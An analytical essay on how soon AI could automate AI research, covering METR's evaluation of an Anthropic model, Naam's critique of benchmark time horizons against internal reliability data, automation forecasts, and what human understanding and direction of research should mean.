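METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but stressed its uncertainty.

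The evidence for the step up came mainly from one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and from what Anthropic told METR in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR made these observations on September 23, before it finished its broader assessment of Anthropic, and recommends the later report for a fuller picture. Anthropic could edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

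Companies need such judgements before full automation arrives, because their safety policies call for action at earlier stages. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed it.

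### Naam's objection

The fast growth in METR's horizons is weak evidence about autonomy if agents are far less reliable in ordinary work. Naam raises this objection by comparing benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. By Naam's figures, agents had an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while the same models' benchmark scores implied more than six hours at both companies. For the best model available on September 1, benchmark scores implied 26.7 hours.

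A constant gap would only delay autonomy. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a horizon that is 33 times too short would catch up in about 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would suggest. If that continued, agents could excel at benchmarks and still need frequent help with real projects.

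One of the three replies Naam records is that the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be the ideal measure. Naam used the index to estimate METR's time horizons, which adds a conversion to the benchmark side of the comparison. The longest estimates are also beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure reliably.

Another reply, that Anthropic may be far ahead, can explain only a small part of the gap. At the current rate of growth, an advantage of 33 times would put Anthropic about a year and a half ahead of OpenAI, but the two companies' best models are much closer than that on public benchmarks. Naam had little or no Anthropic data to test this reply with, and criticises the company for publishing less than OpenAI.

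The third reply, that some real tasks are impossible, is more important than it sounds. A benchmark's designers try to remove tasks that nobody can complete, but an employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or find a file that someone has deleted. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the others to succeed on 80% of all requests. With a constant failure rate, this cuts its 80% horizon by almost three quarters, but its 50% horizon by less than a quarter. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon.

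A feasible request can also have this effect if the requester changes their mind halfway through, because the agent then no longer succeeds unassisted. This can happen on a task of any length, so Naam's comparison at 80% depends heavily on how a company counts unassisted successes.

The gap between the benchmarks and OpenAI's data would be smaller at a 50% success rate. If METR's kind of curve fits OpenAI's unassisted success rates for October, they imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, which would make the gap 10 to 20 times instead of 33. Part of the remaining gap may come from differences in the human timings. METR times contractors who are new to a project, and says a professional who knows the project would probably be faster. If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone familiar with the work, the same task would count as shorter in OpenAI's data than in METR's.

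The 50% horizon also appears to have grown faster than the 80% horizon. The same rough calculation gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March, so it doubled about every five months until October. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, and estimating it requires extending the curve well below the range of the data. Researchers changed what they delegated during those months, so neither growth rate reflects improvement in the models alone.

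These weaknesses make Naam's ratios a poor measure of the models' capability, but they weaken his point about autonomy much less. Someone who wants to stop checking an agent's work cares about reliability of 80% or more, whatever causes the failures. If one request in seven is impossible or misguided, a person who leaves the agent unsupervised depends on it to notice and say so.

### How soon people expect full automation

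OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its earlier goal was to build an automated research intern by September 2026, and it says it has now done so. The 2028 date is a company target, not a neutral forecast, and nobody has specified how often an "automated researcher" may fail or how much help it may get.

Some extrapolations point to an earlier date. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on the share of research that Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Claude can lead a task under human supervision, so even a 100% share wouldn't show that supervision was no longer needed.

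The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a statistical model to forecast when AI will be able to automate coding. Its result depends strongly on whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last. The note for METR points out that changing this one assumption can move the first "Automated Coder" from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to choose between the values. If each doubling takes the same time, horizons keep growing exponentially. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes 3.6 months, all the doublings together, including the first, take

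3.6 ÷ 0.1 = 36 months

so the horizon would become infinite after three years. Nobody should take that literally, but it explains why a small change in the assumption has such a large effect on the date.

Individual forecasters disagree just as widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

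The researcher Ege Erdil, in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The two forecasts overlap more than their headline dates suggest. They also concern slightly different events, since AI could match the best AI researchers long before it can do every job in the economy.

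Past forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too cautious, which favours the earlier dates. Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, predicted a score of only 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

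This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about when people can stop supervising research, because forecasts are easiest to check against benchmark results and revenue. METR has only begun to measure tasks that depend on judgement. Models have improved at these tasks but still do worse than people. Matt Putz, who works on these measurements, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, according to Newsroom America. A forecaster could therefore predict every benchmark result correctly for the next two years and still be badly wrong about how much human work remains.

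### What reliability can't settle

Even with a perfect estimate of an agent's success rate, someone has to decide which losses count. Suppose a faulty booking app would cost the clinic $2,000 in lost appointments and its patients $18,000 through missed treatment. If the clinic counts only its own loss, it can stop checking once the agent's success rate reaches 94%. If it counts the patients' loss too, it has to continue until the rate reaches 99.4%. The agent can calculate both thresholds, but choosing between them requires a judgment about what the clinic owes its patients, and the owner's judgment may differ from what the law requires.

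People may also want to stay involved for reasons other than preventing failures. In October 2026, Mohseni proposed a two-part test of human understanding and human direction, neither of which a success rate measures. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, so it passes any test of reliability, but mathematicians still need an explanation they can follow. The swarms that Gusev and Bernal Neira ran raise the question of direction, because the two researchers chose the broad areas and decided which topics to write up, while the agents came up with nearly everything in between.

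One objection to the first part of the test is that scientists have often managed without full understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and withholding it until then would not have helped patients. If an agent designs a drug that works in careful trials, delaying its use until people understand the mechanism could lead to deaths.

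But doctors did understand the evidence that aspirin worked, and could tell when it was harming a patient. A weaker standard would require people to understand what a result claims, what evidence supports it, and what would show it was wrong. The Yang–Mills committee roughly met this standard when it checked the definitions and left the proof steps to a computer. A laboratory would not meet it by accepting an agent's conclusion because the agent is usually right.

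The second part needs a similar refinement, because a person can make every formal decision and still direct very little of the work. If agents propose 100 projects and a researcher approves the first ten on the list, the agents have in effect set the agenda. If the researcher instead rejects 90 because they wouldn't help patients, or because another group has already answered the question, the researcher has directed the work, even though the agents came up with all 100 ideas.
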